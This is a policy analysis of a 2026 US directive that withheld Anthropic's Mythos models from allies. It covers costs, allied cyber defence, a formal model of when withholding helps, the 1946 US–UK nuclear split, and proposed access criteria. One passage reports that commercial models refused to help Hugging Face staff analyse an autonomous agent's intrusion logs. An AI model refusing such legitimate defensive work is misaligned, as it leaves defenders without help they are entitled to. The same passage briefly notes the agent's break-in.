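The June ban probably cost Anthropic little. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) says the ban "barely moved" its central forecast of a stock market listing in late 2026 at a value near $1.1 trillion, but made bad outcomes more likely. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the forecast's median date.

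A longer exclusion would cost more, because a model earns most of its money early. On the OpenRouter marketplace, the typical frontier model lost half its share of spending in twelve weeks. If a model's sales abroad fell at that rate from the first day, a 30-day delay would lose 22 percent of its potential revenue there, and an eight-week delay would lose 37 percent.

The real loss is probably smaller, because many excluded customers keep paying for the same company's older model, and a developer short of chips can sell the unused capacity to Americans. Lost revenue is therefore a weak argument against brief exclusions, but a strong one if foreign customers switch suppliers permanently. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that current US strategy leaves the country's AI economy on a very shaky foundation.

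### Weaker defences in allied networks

Allied networks hold American secrets, so a weakness in those networks puts the secrets at risk. Suppose the United States and four allies each keep a copy of the same files, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of a breach in a given year. The chance that someone steals the files that year is 9.6 percent. If only the United States uses a new model to halve its risk, the total falls to 8.7 percent. If all five do so, it falls to 4.9 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a country that shares secrets gains little by protecting only itself.

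The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, written by a former Defense Department cyber strategist, agrees with the administration that there is a window for repairs before adversaries get similar models. It puts China's leading models three to eight months behind. Officials want to use that time to repair American systems first, while the paper argues for giving the best tools to as many defenders as possible during those months, even if some attackers get them too.

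Putting American systems first is defensible if allies get access soon afterward. But the June directive also took Mythos 5 away from most American defenders for two weeks, so by the officials' own standard it wasted part of the window. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had called for an end to the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but nobody has published a measurement of the damage.

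Chatham House adds that excluding foreign safety institutes leaves governments with less shared evidence when they need to act together, and does not make the United States readier for a global crisis involving AI, such as a financial crash.

### Trust, and the motive to go elsewhere

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the June ban showed the danger of relying on American models. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that allies will not adopt American AI if Washington keeps restricting it without warning. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government made Anthropic cut off allied governments just after insisting, in NSPM-11, that no supplier should be able to cut off a model the United States needs for its security.

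Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the department's speed in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, saying officials had worked for two weeks to keep America the global leader in AI "while safeguarding our security". That is a fair reply to complaints about the ban's length, but much of the criticism concerns its unpredictability. An announced 30-day delay could damage trust less than an unannounced 19-day ban, because a customer who has lost a model without notice has to pay for a second supplier from then on, even if no further ban comes.

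Companies have themselves tried to reassure customers. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. But a lawsuit could easily take longer than the whole June ban.

So far there is more evidence of allies' anger than of customers leaving. The European Commission, for example, kept seeking access to Mythos after the ban. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that would profit if governments sought alternatives to American models, told Axios that they would work with the American ecosystem where they could and "build around what we can't". RUSI expects restrictions to strengthen the push for domestic models and to help China, whose open models countries can use instead. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

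When foreign customers leave, the country also loses information about how they use AI. An American developer can see how people abroad use its models and stop those who misuse them, but it can't see what they do with a downloaded Chinese model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restriction without a supervised alternative moves activity to places with minimal oversight. One piece of evidence is a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned.

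### A model of who is delayed

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out mathematically when withholding a model does more harm than good. The paper compares four policies: keeping the model under the developer's control, giving it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with hardly any. It considers three groups of users:

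- **Sophisticated adversaries**, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign one.
- **Opportunistic attackers** act mainly when the tools are cheap and easy to get. Withholding can stop many of them.
- **Defenders** are spread across many organisations, and many of them lack the adversaries' ways round a restriction.

If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. In the paper's main example, adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43 years. After one year, 39 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders would still be waiting. Withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

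That alone does not make withholding a mistake, because it may still prevent a lot of harm. In the simplest version of the model, Commey's condition for withholding to be better than publishing the weights can be rearranged as:

**H × ρ/(λ + ρ) > L**

- H is the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the start.
- λ is the speed at which they find a substitute, or 1 divided by their average wait in years.
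- ρ is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future harm counts than a present one.
- L is the net cost of withholding to everyone else. It consists of the protection and other benefits that people lose, minus the opportunistic misuse and irreversible damage that withholding prevents.

The fraction ρ/(λ + ρ) is the share of the adversaries' harm that the delay avoids. With the paper's discount rate of 0.35, an average wait of four months avoids 10 percent of the harm, nine months 21 percent, and two years 41 percent. Most estimates put Chinese developers four to nine months behind American ones. If Chinese agencies had to wait that long, withholding would be worthwhile only if the net loss to everyone else were less than about a tenth to a fifth of the harm those agencies could do.

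The discount rate, ρ, matters a great deal. Suppose a capability is dangerous mainly until defenders have repaired their systems, so that ρ is 2 and the weight given to harm halves about every four months. A six-month wait then avoids 50 percent of the harm from adversaries instead of 15 percent. But defenders also lose more by waiting, because they need the model most in the early months.

Giving selected defenders a head start helps only if they finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of this is:

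**μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

In the paper's main example, defenders take an average of 4.8 months to deploy protection (μ = 2.5). With an eight-week head start, like the one Glasswing's first members had over most organisations abroad, a typical defender would have about a 30 percent chance of finishing in time. A year's head start would raise that to 70 percent.

Commey also compares all four policies in a fuller version, where a large advantage for attackers does disproportionate harm. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards is best in 43.6 percent, a head start for defenders in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8 percent. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that each policy is best. The share for permanent control rises to 32.3 percent with a wider range of assumptions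 and falls to 7.7 percent with a narrower one.

Commey also assumes that each group either has an adequate substitute or has none, although a real substitute may be good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them. Another assumption is that the groups find substitutes independently, which rules out a single leak supplying all of them at once. Commey says the most consequential structural assumption is how the policies rank by their general benefits. None of the main inputs was measured.

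### How far the model applies to allies

Selling access to an ally is much less risky than publishing weights. The developer can refuse suspicious requests and withdraw the model later, and opportunistic attackers do not automatically gain access. Sophisticated adversaries gain only if the ally's access gives them another way to steal or copy the model. In the formula, H should therefore include only the extra harm from such theft or copying, while L still includes the protection the ally loses without access. This makes withholding a model from a well-vetted ally harder to justify than withholding weights from the public.

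Allies may also find substitutes sooner than the defenders in the paper do. When the EU lacked access to Mythos, it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. If Washington restricts only one company, allied defenders may have a shorter wait than Chinese agencies, in which case adversaries get no advantage in access. If it restricts every American developer, allies may have to wait for a Chinese model, which Chinese agencies can probably use at least as early. The broadest restriction is therefore the most likely to hurt allies more than the adversary.

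Safeguards, as well as nationality, can keep defenders from using the newest models. In July, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The platform's staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The developers' safeguards made the models refuse because the material contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model running on their own machines. Commey notes that the case does not show how often such refusals happen.

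The model counts everyone's welfare, but American officials may care more about Americans or want a lead over allies for its own sake. It also treats each release as a separate decision, so it cannot include how a surprise ban reduces trust in the next American product.

### The nuclear precedent

In 1946, the United States cut a close ally off from an important technology. In *The AI Kill Switch*, Ojha calls this perhaps the closest historical analogy to the June directive.

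In August 1943, President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill agreed to share work on the atomic bomb. The *Quebec Agreement* cites the need for speed and calls it "improvident" to build large plants on both sides of the Atlantic. Neither country could use the bomb against a third party, or tell a third party about it, without the other's consent.

Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum from the early 1950s, describes how atomic sharing between the two countries broke down. In 1944 the American and British leaders agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both decided to end it. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation". But when Britain asked for help with plutonium reactors, Truman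 answered that the phrase covered only basic science. American officials also worried about building such reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, of August 1946, which made it illegal to share most of this knowledge with any foreign country. Officials had already been refusing Britain for months, and the law made that negotiating position hard for any president to reverse.

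The refusal gave Britain little reason to be generous with uranium. Under an arrangement from July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain accumulated far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in late 1947, largely to get that ore. The settlement of January 1948 gave the United States most of the new supply. In return, Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, though the Americans interpreted them more narrowly than Britain wanted. Britain also lost its say over the use of the bomb, because the settlement replaced the Quebec Agreement.

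Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had been learning details of the bomb's design from spies at the Los Alamos laboratory. They included Theodore Hall, an American, and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British mission. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Britain did not test one until October 1952. The 1946 law had come too late to stop the wartime leaks, but defenders of withholding can fairly point out that Fuchs reached Los Alamos through an ally.

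Full sharing resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik. Congress changed the law to let the United States exchange weapons information with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own weapons. Britain qualified by doing the duplicate work that the Quebec Agreement was meant to avoid.

With AI too, an ally with enough money and skill may build what it cannot get, and a ban on sharing with allies does little about secrets that spies already have. As with chipmaking machines and memory chips today, the leader needed uranium from the ally it excluded.

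The comparison is weaker because AI advances so quickly. Britain first tested an atomic bomb more than six years after the McMahon Act, but a bomb of 1945 design was still formidable in 1952. If an ally took six years to match one of today's AI models, that model would be long out of date. Nobody sold atomic bombs, but an ally without Mythos can buy another company's model or download a Chinese one. Exclusion therefore hurts it less and gives it less reason to start a national project. However, American companies lose paying customers when Washington withholds a model, which was hardly a concern with bombs.

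If an ally built its own frontier model, the result would not necessarily be bad for the United States. American companies would lose sales and Washington would lose some bargaining power, but the alliance would gain a second supplier.

### Who should decide, and on what criteria

In June the decision rested largely with one person, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. When he allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again, he wrote, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

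Other offices also control access. The NSA's director decides which models qualify for the government's early preview, and the Office of the National Cyber Director asked for models to be withheld from British testers. The administration dropped that request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. In July a White House official denied approving private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although CNBC's sources said otherwise. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that membership of the "trusted partner" programme is one of the most sought-after things in corporate America and that outsiders are confused about it.

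The Commerce Department could reasonably hold the legal power to refuse allies access to AI models, because it already runs export controls. But refusing an ally largely harms the work that the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do with that ally, so they should take part in the decision. Their review would be slow in an emergency, so Commerce could act alone at first, with its order expiring after a few weeks unless the other agencies confirmed it.

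Congress could write this procedure into law. A congressional letter of 18 June, Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), said the directive appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers. Fixing the list of excluded countries by statute as well would be risky, since Britain had to wait twelve years after the McMahon Act for full sharing to resume.

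Allies want to help set the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be included, so that countries apply similar standards instead of having them imposed. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI. Here’s why* advises Australia to accept some reliance on American models and try to shape its own access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, and that only countries with internationally certified AI regulation may import advanced chips. This would give allies a share in the model, but it would take far longer to negotiate than rules for access.

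RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what those refused can do about it. It contrasts the classified American threshold with the published rules of the EU's AI Act. It also suggests borrowing principles from information security, such as giving each user only the access needed for a task, for a limited time. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* describes a matrix for weighing access against risk when outside evaluators test a model. Governments could adapt the matrix for allied users.

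Commey wants anyone who restricts a model to name the groups affected, estimate how soon each could get a substitute, and say what would make them reconsider the decision. The criteria below combine these ideas with the evidence from 2026. They reflect a judgement about what a government could publish without revealing secrets.

| Criterion | What the applicant or government would have to show |
|---|---|
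| Security of the user | Verified staff, protected accounts and no undisclosed links to a hostile state, with the same test for American and allied organisations |
| Need | A specific task, such as checking power-grid software, that available models do worse |
| Ability to act | Enough engineers to repair the flaws the model finds |
| Added risk | Evidence that this user's access would help an adversary who lacks another route |
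| Recourse | Written reasons for a refusal, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal |
| Expiry | A date on which the restriction ends unless officials renew it |

The government could publish all of these criteria without revealing its evidence about a particular spy. SK Telecom, for example, could then have learned which requirement it had failed, and South Korea's government could have answered the allegation.

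An expiry date matters more for restrictions on AI than for those on most other exports, because others catch up so quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the June directive, states that unilateral controls are generally less effective when the same item is widely available from foreign sources. Officials could apply this by testing the best available foreign models every few months. Once one of those models could do the work that justified a restriction, officials would have to lift the restriction or give a new reason for it.
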